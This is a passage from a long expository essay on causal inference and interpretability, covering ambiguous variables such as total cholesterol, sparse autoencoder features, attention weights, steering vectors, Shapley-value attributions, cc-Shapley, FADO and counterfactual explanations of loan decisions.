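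Eronen mainly worries that many psychological terms do not refer to a single thing that could cause the measurements. When patients report "impaired concentration", some mean that their mind goes blank, others that unwanted thoughts interrupt them, and others that they drift off topic. These probably have different causes and effects. The problem is treating the three as one variable, so better questionnaires cannot fix it.

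### Variables with no definite effect

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use cholesterol to show what goes wrong when a variable combines different causes. Total cholesterol includes HDL, which helps prevent heart disease, and LDL, which causes it. In their invented example, each can be low or high:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
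|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Setting someone's total cholesterol to medium has no single effect on their risk of heart disease, because the effect depends on how the treatment changes HDL and LDL. In this example, the probability of heart disease becomes 0.1 if the treatment produces high HDL and low LDL, and 0.8 if it produces low HDL and high LDL. Suppose 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL. Then 61% of those who happen to have medium total cholesterol get heart disease, but this figure is only an average of the two probabilities, weighted by how common each combination is.

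A randomized trial would correctly measure the effect of one particular drug or diet, but its results would not show that another way of reaching the same total could have the opposite effect. Spirtes and Scheines consider it misleading to report one such number without saying that others are possible. They prefer to give the whole range, assign probabilities to the different ways of setting the variable, or answer "can't tell".

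Adjusting for LDL does not help either. As Dong (2022) points out in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, changing total cholesterol while holding LDL fixed is the same as changing HDL. The remedy is to replace total cholesterol with two variables, LDL and HDL.

A combined variable can still have a definite effect on some outcomes. In a second version of the example, both ways of reaching medium total cholesterol give a 0.3 probability of heart disease. Setting the total to medium then has a definite effect on heart disease, but not on another disease that only HDL causes. That disease occurs in 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of those with low HDL.

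Woodward and others hold that a variable is suitable for studying an effect only if there are well-defined interventions on it. The best choice of variables also depends on whether researchers want to explain or only to predict. Woodward argues that once they have chosen a goal, the facts about the system determine which variables serve it, so causation is not a matter of taste.

Finer variables are not always better. Dong notes that coarse variables are often easier to measure and can reveal patterns that finer ones obscure. For instance, species diversity can reasonably be treated as a cause of an ecosystem's stability if researchers compare ecosystems in which species interact in similar ways.

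The same question arises for concepts used to explain language models. "Harmful request" covers requests for insults and for weapon designs, and a model might refuse only requests for weapon designs. The effect of making a request more harmful would then depend on how someone does it. The average effect over a set of prompts would be accurate for that set, but would change with the mix of requests.

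### Features from sparse autoencoders

Instead of starting from human concepts, researchers can look for variables in the activations themselves. A popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to approximate a model's activations as a sum of directions from a long list, called a dictionary:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here a is the model's activations at some point, b is a constant, each d is a direction, and each f is the strength of that direction for the current input. Training rewards an accurate approximation and penalizes using many directions at once, so nearly all strengths are zero for any given input. Researchers call each entry in the dictionary a feature and give it a label, such as "medicine", based on the texts for which it is strong.

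One way to check whether these features are the variables the model uses is to see whether sparse autoencoders of different sizes find the same features. Lin and Liu describe experiments in which Leask and colleagues (2025) inserted features from a larger sparse autoencoder into a smaller one for the same model. About a third of the larger autoencoder's features were missing from the smaller one. In other experiments, features from the larger autoencoder were combinations of features from the smaller one.

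The missing third is not very surprising, since a small dictionary may lack room for everything. The combinations are more troubling, because if a "Paris" feature in one dictionary corresponds to "France" plus "capital city" in another, the researcher's choice of dictionary size helps determine what counts as a single variable.

Adding five times a direction d to the activations is one exact change, and its effect on the output is the same whether or not other dictionaries contain d. Lin and Liu therefore claim too much when they conclude that attributing causal behavior to individual features is unjustified if no dictionary is the right one. The experiments do undermine the stronger claim that the feature is *the* variable the model uses. That claim requires conditions under which the features can be recovered uniquely.

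The label given to a feature can create a problem like the one with cholesterol. Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for medicine, and a larger one has separate features for drug doses and hospital visits. If the model refuses questions about doses but answers those about visits, then "strengthen the concept of medicine" has no definite effect on refusals, although "add 5d" does.

Labels also need better evidence than they usually get. In a common procedure, a language model writes a description of a feature, and researchers score the description by how well it predicts where the feature is active in new text. Joshi and colleagues cite a study by Heap and colleagues (2025) in which such scores could be high even for features of transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with random weights. An untrained network still receives real text, so some directions in its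 activations will track particular words. A high score therefore shows that a feature tracks something in the text, but not that the model has learned to use it.

### Changing more than the target

Sometimes a variable has a definite effect, but the available interventions also change something else. Exercise and dieting both reduce obesity, for example, but exercise also lowers the risk of death in other ways. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that interventions on obesity are ill-defined because the two methods would lead to different death rates.

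Dong replies that these differences may come from the side effects of the interventions rather than from any ambiguity in obesity. Suppose an exercise program lowers the risk of death by 5 percentage points and a diet that causes the same weight loss lowers it by 3. If exercise without weight loss would lower the risk by 2 points, and the effects add up, then both trials imply that the weight loss accounts for 3 points. Researchers can also remove a side effect by adjusting for a variable on its path to the outcome. An imprecise intervention is therefore a source of bias that researchers can sometimes correct, whereas total cholesterol has no single effect to estimate.

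In psychology, correcting for side effects is much harder. A therapy that improves someone's mood may also help them sleep and lead them to see more of their friends. In *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, Eronen (2018) argues that interventions on mental states are likely to be imprecise and "soft" (they influence a state without replacing its usual causes). He sees no existing tools for drawing causal conclusions from such interventions. Dong is more optimistic about interventions with only one of these faults, since economists and others routinely learn from soft interventions. But Dong doubts that interventions with several faults will be of much use.

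The philosopher John Campbell raised a more fundamental objection, which Kaiserman (2018) discusses in *Interventionism and mental surgery*. On Woodward's account, an intervention takes complete control of its target. To intervene on a belief, an experimenter would have to cut it off from the evidence and reasons that normally shape it, which would suspend the person's ability to think for themselves about the matter. Campbell concludes that the account needs amending before it can apply to psychology.

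By contrast, Rescorla's *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation* (2018) defends the use of interventions, drawing on research that models perception as a combination of prior expectations and sensory evidence. On this view, psychology explains behavior by specifying how it would have differed if an intervention had altered a mental state. This is compatible with much of what Eronen says, because a claim about what would happen under an ideal intervention can be meaningful, and even true, when no one can reliably test it.

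Researchers avoid some of these difficulties when they study neural networks. Overwriting an activation completely replaces its usual causes, so the intervention is not soft, and researchers can read every other activation to see what else changed. But they can know that 300 activations changed without knowing which concepts changed, and at the level of concepts the intervention can be just as imprecise as a therapy.

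### The argument about attention weights

Some researchers have argued that even the parts of a network cannot be changed precisely enough to support causal explanations. Their main example is attention, the step in which a network combines information from different words. The network gives each of these words a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. Researchers often displayed these weights as heat maps, assuming that the words with the largest weights mattered most to the output.

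Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, summarize three studies from 2019 that tested this assumption:

- Jain and Wallace found very different sets of weights that led to the same output, and in some cases could scramble the weights at random without reducing accuracy.
- Serrano and Smith set many of the weights to zero, in some cases more than 90% of them, without affecting performance.
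- Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that some of the tasks were too easy to need attention at all. On harder tasks, there was much less room for alternative weights if they had to come from a model whose parts had been trained together.

Grimsley and colleagues accept that attention is not explanation, but for a more general reason. They argue that a causal explanation requires surgical interventions, which must hold all other relevant variables constant. Because attention weights depend on earlier layers of the same system, Grimsley and colleagues conclude that nobody can intervene on the weights surgically, and that the weights therefore cannot causally explain the output.

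The requirement to keep everything else constant is stricter than Woodward's, which lets the target affect the outcome through other variables unless the question is about a direct effect. For example, Grimsley and colleagues say that surgical interventions cannot explain the relationship between two variables, D and H, when D affects H only through other variables. By that standard, a drug that cures a disease by killing a bacterium would not explain the patient's recovery.

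The experiments seem to meet even the stricter requirement. According to Grimsley and colleagues, the attention layer in these studies was the final one. An experimenter who overwrites its weights and leaves the input alone therefore does not change any earlier activations. The weights normally depend on the earlier layers, but overwriting them removes that dependence, just as the nail through the barometer's dial stops the reading from depending on the air pressure. Grimsley and colleagues also object that changing the weights does not change the output smoothly, but Woodward's account does not require this, and flipping a light switch does not change the light smoothly either.

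Changing one weight means changing at least one other, because the weights must sum to 1. Suppose three words have weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and a researcher raises the first to 0.6. The other two must now share 0.4 instead of 0.8. Both could be halved, to 0.25 and 0.15, or the second could drop to 0.1 while the third stays at 0.3. These changes may affect the output differently, so "raise the first weight to 0.6" is ambiguous in the same way as "set total cholesterol to medium". The experimenters avoided this ambiguity by specifying the whole set of weights.

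The experiments are therefore evidence about causes. If replacing the attention weights leaves the output unchanged, then the output for that input did not depend on the difference between the two sets of weights. This is a good reason to distrust a heat map, and it rests on successful interventions, not on the impossibility of intervening. The result may differ between tasks and models, so it does not show that attention weights never matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter's point about training concerns a separate question, which is what weights a trained model could have ended up with.

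### Side effects of steering

Kazei's push along the refusal direction is an example of steering, in which researchers strengthen or weaken a concept in a model by adding a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations. Researchers often make a steering vector by averaging the activations over prompts that involve the concept and subtracting the average over prompts that do not. The result contains everything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, including any differences the researchers did not intend.

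In Kazei's data, for example, nearly all the refused questions named a year. Suppose that naming a year was 80 percentage points more common among the refused questions than among the others, and that each property adds its own fixed direction to the activations. Subtracting the averages would then give

v = r + 0.8t

where r is the direction for refusal and t is the direction for naming a year. Adding v to the activations strengthens both. Using sets of prompts that name years equally often would remove t, but researchers can balance only the properties they think of.

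Side effects can occur even if each direction represents just one concept, because the directions may overlap. Let u and w be directions of length 1 for two concepts, and suppose the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3. A push of size 10 along u then changes the reading along w by

w · (a + 10u) − w · a = 10 × 0.3 = 3

Whether this affects the output depends on whether later layers use w.

Experiments have found that steering can be unreliable and imprecise. Joshi and colleagues cite Tan and colleagues (2024) for an example of a probe that reads a concept accurately but whose direction does not reliably change the model's behavior. They also cite Mueller and colleagues (2025), who documented how entanglement between features limits what researchers can do by changing one feature at a time.

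An intervention can also have the expected effect for the wrong reason. Lin and Liu report that Makelov and colleagues (2024) changed activations along what appeared to be the direction for a known feature and saw the expected change in behavior. Intervening along a perpendicular direction in the same small region of the activations produced the same change, so the effect did not show that the first direction was special.

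Comparing a steering vector with random pushes of the same size helps rule out general disruption, including the effects of pushing activations outside their normal range. Removing random directions served the same purpose in the BERT experiments. But a random push is unlikely to contain the same unwanted concept as the steering vector, so this comparison cannot rule out side effects caused by that concept.

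Researchers can apply Dong's second remedy to networks for that purpose. If they suspect that a refusal vector also strengthens the concept of a year, they can apply the vector at one layer and then, at later layers, reset the reading along the year direction to its value without steering. If the refusals persist, they did not depend on that reading. The test's reliability depends on how well the chosen direction represents the concept, and researchers must repeat the test for each side effect they suspect.

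Another check is to change the concept by a method other than steering, such as rewriting the prompt. Rewriting also has side effects, but probably different ones. If steering and rewriting change the refusal rate by similar amounts when they change the concept equally, the concept is a more plausible cause than two unrelated side effects that happen to match. If the results differ, either the concept has no definite effect or at least one of the interventions changed something else that affects refusal.

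## What feature attributions show about the model and about the world

Steering a network can unintentionally change other concepts. Changing a model's input is usually more precise, because a researcher can overwrite one entry and leave the others alone. A feature attribution condenses many such changes into one score per input. Someone who reads that age added 0.3 to a patient's predicted risk might conclude that the model uses age, that entering a lower age would reduce the prediction, or that age causes the disease. The score may support one of these claims without supporting the others.

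### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In feature attribution, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output. Let v(S) be the output we would expect if we knew only the inputs in the set S. With two inputs, the Shapley value of input 1 is

φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

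The first bracket is the change in the expected output when we learn input 1 first, and the second is the change when we learn it after input 2. With n inputs, the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The scores for all the inputs add up to the difference between the output and the average output.

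A model built for two inputs cannot run on one, so the value function v needs a rule for absent inputs. One rule, conditioning, averages the output over cases that match the known inputs. The other, intervening, fixes the known inputs and draws the rest from the data without regard to them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the choice of rule as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution. The two rules agree in general only when the inputs are independent.

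The model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ ignores its second input. Suppose both inputs follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), their correlation is 0.8, and we want to explain the output for x₁ = x₂ = 1.

| Known inputs | Expected output, conditioning | Expected output, intervening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. Among cases with x₂ = 1, the average of x₁ is 0.8, but entering x₂ = 1 by hand has no effect on x₁. The scores under conditioning are

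φ₁ = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0.8) = 0.6

φ₂ = ½ (0.8 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.4

Under intervening, they are φ₁ = 1 and φ₂ = 0.

### The argument for intervening

SHAP is the best-known software for computing Shapley values. Its creators, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, defined the scores by conditioning. These scores were hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee approximated them by treating the inputs as independent, which amounts to intervening. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation.

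Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation was right all along and the definition was wrong. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers that someone enters into the program. The real features may affect each other in complicated ways. But the entered numbers affect only the output, and changing one leaves the others as they were. The effect of setting some entries is therefore

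E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

where X_rest follows its usual distribution. This is the intervening rule, and the only causal knowledge it needs is that the program's inputs cause its output.

The argument is convincing for anyone who wants to know what the program uses. Suppose x₁ is income and x₂ is a neighborhood score. An auditor who computed Shapley values by conditioning would get 0.4 for the neighborhood score and might accuse the bank of using it, although the program never does. Conditioning is still useful for measuring how much we could learn about someone's prediction from their neighborhood. A regulator worried about unequal outcomes may care about this even if the program uses only income.

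### Impossible inputs

Intervening has its own drawback, because it can combine feature values that never occur together. *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* (Watson, 2022) discusses an example from Giles Hooker and Lucas Mentch. To measure the importance of pregnancy in a model that also uses sex, this kind of method uses predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The training data contained no pregnant men, so the model's predictions for them may be arbitrary.

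Intervening and conditioning can give different scores. Suppose a model outputs 10 for pregnant men and 0 for everyone else, and half the population is male. The output is 0 for every real person. For a pregnant woman, intervening keeps pregnancy fixed and draws sex from the whole population. Half of the draws are "male", so v(pregnant) = 0.5 × 10 = 5. Pregnancy then gets a score of 2.5 and being female gets −2.5, while conditioning gives 0 for both.

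The scores of 2.5 and −2.5 correctly describe the program, which would output 10 for a pregnant man. In Woodward's terms, entering that combination is a legitimate intervention on the software. The objection is that the scores depend on changes outside the range anyone cares about. Intervening can therefore give an input credit for behavior that never occurs in use, while conditioning can give credit to an input the model ignores.

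### Why the scores do not predict the effect of a change

Even when every input is realistic, a Shapley value may not show how the output would respond to a change. Suppose a bank's model scores applicants by income alone, measured in units of $10,000, and an applicant has an income of 5. The comparison case, called the baseline, has an income of 0. Here are two possible models:

- Model A outputs the income, so the applicant scores 5.
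- Model B outputs 1.5 times the income up to an income of 4, and then loses one point for each further unit. The applicant scores 6 − 1 = 5.

Both models output 0 at the baseline, so income gets an attribution of 5 in both. But a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's score under model A and lower it under model B.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output at the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's rate of change along a straight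 line from the baseline to the actual input.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighborhood in which we want to predict the model's behavior. It also assumes that the model comes from a class flexible enough to combine any behavior of interest inside the neighborhood with straight-line pieces outside it, such as neural networks of moderate size. Under these conditions, if a rule uses only the attribution to decide between two local behaviors, such as "rising" and "falling", its worst-case probabilities of being right about rising models and about falling models add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

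This result concerns the worst case, and attributions do work for some models, such as linear ones. But they also fail on ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets and varied single inputs by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether increasing an input would raise the output and at identifying which inputs the output was most sensitive to. Simpler methods, such as taking the output's rate of change at the actual input, did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

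SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity, so Sarpong and Commey are not quite right to summarize the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. However, a score with these properties depends on the model's behavior far from the case in question. For small enough changes to the input, the rate of change of the model's output is a reliable guide. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change and running the model again, as many times as necessary.

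### Adding a causal graph of the world

Changing only the income entry on a loan application leaves out the savings that a higher real income would probably have brought. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) includes such effects in the score. It defines v(S) as the model's expected output after an intervention sets the real features in S and the other real features respond.

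This requires a causal graph of the features. In the example with f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, three different graphs fit the same correlation of 0.8:

| How the real features are related | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ causes X₂ | 1 | 0 |
| A third variable causes both | 1 | 0 |
| X₂ causes X₁ | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In the last row, x₂ has an indirect effect. The model ignores x₂, but setting it to 1 raises the average of X₁, which the model uses, to 0.8. Heskes and colleagues can report direct and indirect effects separately. In a variant that always counts causes before their effects, x₂ would get the full 0.8 and x₁ the remaining 0.2. They think the choice between the variants may depend on the context.

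The paper that introduced causal Shapley values gives the example of a model that predicts bike rentals from the temperature and ignores the season. Ordinary interventional Shapley values give the same explanation for a 13-degree day in fall and a 13-degree day in winter. Causal Shapley values can reflect that 13 degrees is warm for winter and cool for fall. This may be closer to what people want from an explanation, but it depends on having the right causal graph, which the data alone usually cannot settle. The scores also still explain the model's prediction, so if the model is wrong about what makes people rent bikes, the scores will be wrong about it too.

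### Faithful to the model or to the world

Watson argues that much of the dispute over attributions comes from an ambiguity in the word "faithful". He imagines a patient, Jack, whom a model unexpectedly diagnoses with a rare disease. If Jack asks for an explanation, he may want to know why the model produced this diagnosis or what in his body accounts for the disease. Researchers can answer the first question by changing the model's inputs, provided the model is fixed, involves no randomness and takes little compute to run. They might find that entering a lower heart rate would have changed the diagnosis. But heart rate may only stand in for some unmeasured process that causes the disease, so lowering Jack's heart rate might not help him.

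Watson recommends handling absent inputs by intervention when auditing a model, and by conditional measures together with a structural causal model when learning about the world. The first recommendation agrees with Janzing and colleagues. The second depends heavily on the structural causal model, because conditional measures alone can assign importance to a variable that has nothing to do with the outcome.

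### Suppressor variables

Suppose a shipping company wants to predict the weight of some cargo, Y, from the weight of the loaded crate, X₁, and the weight of the empty crate, X₂. With D for the crate's weight,

X₁ = Y + D

X₂ = D

The best predictor, X₁ − X₂, is exactly right. It relies on X₂ even though heavy crates are no more likely than light ones to contain heavy cargo. Statisticians call X₂ a suppressor because it helps the predictor only by removing noise from another variable.

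Let all the weights be differences from the average, in kilograms, and let Y and D be normally distributed. Suppose a loaded crate has average weight, so x₁ = 0, but the crate itself is 1 kilogram heavier than average, so x₂ = 1. The prediction is that the cargo is 1 kilogram lighter than average.

| Method | Score of loaded weight | Score of crate weight |
|---|---|---|
| Intervening | 0 | −1 |
| Conditioning | −0.5 | −0.5 |

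Intervening attributes the entire prediction to the crate. This correctly describes the model, because the prediction would have been average if the entry for the crate had been average. Anyone who reads the score as a fact about shipping will wrongly conclude that heavy crates go with light cargo. Conditioning gives the crate a smaller score but leads to the same mistake.

Martin and Haufe (2026) give a medical version in *cc-Shapley*. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise the glucose reading, and 15% of patients in the simulated population have diabetes. Their equations imply that a patient with a reading of 130 has an 87% probability of diabetes after eating 40 grams of carbohydrates, but only 1% after eating 80 grams, because the larger breakfast is enough to explain the reading. The Shapley values therefore make a big breakfast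 look protective against diabetes. Among patients with the same reading, breakfast size and diabetes are correlated in the same way as the scholarship holders' talents.

Scoring each variable on its own would avoid this problem, but it would miss variables that matter only in combination. If Y equals 1 exactly when two fair coins land differently, neither coin alone predicts Y.

### cc-Shapley

Martin and Haufe propose to keep the combinations but treat the other variables differently. To score a feature X in the context of other features S, their method, cc-Shapley, uses

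E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

and then averages over contexts with the usual Shapley weights. The method observes the feature of interest but sets the context by intervention. Here Y is the real outcome and not the model's output.

In the crate example, setting the loaded weight by hand, say by forcing the scale to a certain reading, disconnects it from both the cargo and the crate. The crate's weight then carries no information about the cargo and gets a score of 0, while the loaded weight gets −0.5. These scores do not add up to the prediction of −1, so cc-Shapley avoids crediting the suppressor but loses completeness.

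In another simulated example, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index appear to lower the risk of diabetes, because body mass and diabetes both affect blood sugar. With cc-Shapley, a high body mass index was associated with a higher risk. Martin and Haufe also used real measurements of proteins in cells to predict the amount of a protein called PKA. Another protein, PKC, had a slight positive association with PKA, but ordinary Shapley values made its contribution look mixed or negative. With cc-Shapley, its contribution was positive.

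A high cc-Shapley score still does not mean that changing the feature would change the outcome. In the Z-X-Y example, where X has no effect on Y, the score of X = 1 is

½ (0.74 − 0.5) + ½ (0.5 − 0.5) = 0.12

The first term is the ordinary confounded association, which remains because the method only observes X. Martin and Haufe chose this deliberately. If they had also set X by intervention, the method would give a glucose reading no importance as an indicator of diabetes, because changing the reading does not cause the disease. The method therefore finds features that carry information about an outcome, which is useful for diagnosis, but it does not show which features to change to alter the outcome.

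The method also requires a known causal graph with no hidden common causes. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of features, because the method fits two models for every combination of a feature and a context.

### The customer retention example

The documentation of SHAP includes a warning against using its scores to decide what to change. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, simulated 10,000 customers whose subscriptions were up for renewal. They trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict who would renew. Because they had written the simulation, they could compare the SHAP scores with the true effects:

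| Feature | Effect suggested by SHAP | True effect on renewal | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | Positive | None | Customers who need the product use it more and report more bugs |
| Discount | Negative | Slightly positive | Customers with less need for the product get larger discounts |
| Ad spending | Positive | None | The company spends more on frequent users and after recent upgrades |
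| Sales calls | Positive but too small | Positive | Some of the credit goes to the interactions that the calls lead to |
| State of the economy | Positive | Positive | No difference, because the economy is independent of the other features |

Customers who report bugs are more likely to renew, so a finance department can still use the model's predictions to estimate revenue. But adding bugs to the product would not raise renewals.

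Dillon and colleagues corrected the result for ad spending with double machine learning, a form of adjustment for confounders. They predicted ad spending and renewals separately from the other features, then checked whether the errors of the two predictions were related. They correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). The same procedure wrongly estimated a large negative effect for discounts, because the company had no record of how much each customer needed the product. Finding the true effect would require a source of randomness, such as offering discounts by lottery.

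### FADO

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, try to estimate such effects without an experiment or a known causal graph. Their quantity of interest for each feature is

τᵢ = (E[Y | do(Xᵢ = 1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)]) / σ_Y

where each feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of the outcome. They generated a large number of random structural causal models, calculated the true effects in each, and trained a neural network to predict these effects from a table of ordinary observations. The resulting network, FADO, takes a new table and returns an estimate for every feature. It does not explain a predictive model at all, only the process behind the data.

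Flaxman and colleagues first tested FADO on five simple structures, which they call motifs, with 50 random versions of each:

| Motif | Feature | True effect | FADO | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause: X₁ → Y | X₁ | 1.33 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Recorded confounder: X₁ ← Z → Y | X₁ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Chain: X₁ → X₂ → Y | X₁ | 1.08 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Chain: X₁ → X₂ → Y | X₂ | 1.58 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
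| Effect of the outcome: Y → X₁ | X₁ | 0 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Common effect: X₁ → C ← Y | C | 0 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

SHAP gave high scores to variables caused by the outcome, because they help to predict it. It gave the first variable in the chain a score near zero, because X₂ already contains that variable's information. FADO distinguished causes from other features in every motif, but it underestimated the causes' effects, in two cases by about half.

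On larger simulated systems with five features, the correlation between FADO's estimates and the true effects was 0.98 for linear systems with non-Gaussian noise, 0.83 with hidden confounders, and 0.79 for linear systems with Gaussian noise. SHAP's correlations in these three settings were between 0.48 and 0.52. The test systems came from the same families as the training systems, which favors FADO.

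The lower figures reflect a limit that more training cannot remove. Suppose X and Y follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.6. If X causes Y, the effect of X is 1.2, and if Y causes X, it is 0. The two possibilities produce identical data. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is an average of the two effects, weighted by how common each possibility was in training. If they were equally common, the estimate is 0.6, which is wrong in both cases. If X caused Y in nine out of ten training systems, the same data would give 1.08. With data like these, FADO's answer partly depends on an assumption its developers made when they chose the training systems.

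Tests on real data were less favorable. In one, Flaxman and colleagues took features from a real study, simulated outcomes, and added decoys with no effect. FADO assigned average effects of 0.18 to 0.53 to decoys that were correlated with a true cause, although the paper describes it as reliably giving such proxies zero effect. In another, they used a marketing trial that randomly assigned customers to get an e-mail or not, and added a column equal to the outcome plus noise. FADO estimated an effect of 1.03 for this column, when the true effect was 0, and −0.01 for the e-mail, when the true effect was 0.22. It did better on 124 other randomized trials without decoys, where its estimated treatment effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the trials' results.

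### Attributions as hypotheses about the world

People often describe attributions as "hypothesis-generating", which can mean little more than "interesting". The term is more useful with a strict definition. A result is hypothesis-generating for a causal claim if it meets three conditions:

- The claim names an intervention and predicts its outcome.
- The result is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.
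- Some rival explanation of the result remains, and it predicts a different outcome for the intervention.

A result that fails the second condition is not evidence for the claim. If no rival explanation remains, the result supports the claim itself and is more than a source of hypotheses. In the retention example, the negative score for discounts suggests that smaller discounts would raise renewals. The rival explanation is that customers with little need for the product get larger discounts, in which case smaller discounts would not help. Randomly assigning discounts would distinguish the two.

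Flaxman and colleagues' simulations offer some evidence on the second condition. SHAP scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with true effects, so features with high scores were more likely to be causes. But the ordinary correlation between each feature and the outcome, which is much simpler to calculate, did at least as well as SHAP in all eight of their settings and usually better, so SHAP had no advantage there for choosing which causes to test.

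They also used a physical system in which researchers can check such hypotheses by experiment. The light tunnel, which Gamella and colleagues built to test causal methods, contains colored lights, polarizing filters and several sensors. The task was to predict the reading of one light sensor from the settings of the device and the readings of other sensors, using 10,000 measurements. Each score suggests a hypothesis of the form "changing this would change the sensor's reading":

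| Feature | SHAP | FADO | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue light | 0.69 | 0.66 | 1.70 |
| Green light | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| Infrared sensor | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Red light | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.52 |

The experiments varied the brightness of each color and confirmed that all three have an effect, in the order SHAP had ranked them. The infrared sensor has no effect because it only receives light. Covering it with tape would change its own reading but not the other sensor's. But the two sensors' readings have a correlation of 0.90 because the same lights reach both. SHAP scored the infrared sensor slightly above the red light, and FADO scored it above everything else. The infrared estimate was also among FADO's most uncertain, which would have been a reason to test it first.

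## Explaining a single decision: counterfactuals, actual causes and stated reasons

A feature attribution scores every input, but someone whose loan application has failed usually wants to know only why the bank refused and what would have changed the decision. Suppose a bank's model adds an applicant's yearly income to half of their savings, and refuses the loan if the total, their "means", is below 50,000. It also refuses anyone who owes more than 20,000. Maya earns 35,000, has savings of 20,000 and owes 10,000. Her means are 45,000, so the model refuses her application.

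### Nearest counterfactuals

A nearest-counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the inputs that would have produced the desired output. For example, Maya might hear that she would have got the loan if her income had been 5,000 higher.

"Smallest" requires a measure of distance. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, sets out the one that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2018. For actual inputs x and changed inputs x′, it is

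d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much input k typically varies between people. The method then looks for the x′ that minimizes

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output, y′ is the desired output, and λ is a weight large enough to make the two match.

Maya would also have got the loan with 10,000 more in savings. If the median absolute deviation is 20,000 for both inputs, the change in income has a distance of 0.25 and the change in savings has a distance of 0.5, so the bank reports income. But if savings vary more between applicants, with a deviation of 50,000, the distance for savings falls to 0.2 and the bank reports savings instead, even though the model treats Maya the same way in both cases.

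### Do nearest counterfactuals identify causes?

Baron judges these explanations by Woodward's definition of a direct cause. He looks for two guarantees about the model, rather than about the world: that everything an explanation cites is a cause of the model's output, and that the explanation omits no cause.

Nearest counterfactuals are guaranteed not to identify false causes. Changing only Maya's income entry, to 40,000, is an intervention that changes the output. If a counterfactual changes several entries at once, Baron treats them as a single variable with several components. For example, if Maya owed 30,000, she would need both higher means and lower debts. Neither change would be enough alone, but the two together are a cause, and Baron calls each one "part of a cause".

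His definition of a part is too broad. Changing Maya's income and postcode together would also get her the loan, so her postcode counts as part of a cause even though the model never uses it. The definition must also require that no smaller group of changes would have worked.

The guarantee of completeness fails because the search keeps only the nearest changes. Suppose the model would also have approved Maya's application if it had listed a different race. A dishonest bank could choose a distance measure that counts any change of race as larger than any change of income, and race would never appear in an explanation. An honest bank could also leave race out by reporting only changes that applicants can make. An explanation that gives good advice can therefore be useless to someone who wants to contest the decision.

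Baron's remedy is to give applicants two lists. One contains practical counterfactuals. The other is a searchable database of every cause and every group of inputs that jointly form a cause. The second list could require a great deal of computation, because twenty inputs form more than a million possible groups, each with many combinations of values to try. Baron leaves open whether this is feasible.

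### When changing one input changes others

If inputs depend on each other, Baron recommends grouping them under one variable so that nobody treats them as independent. This grouping is unnecessary for questions about the model itself, because changing one input entry does not change the others.

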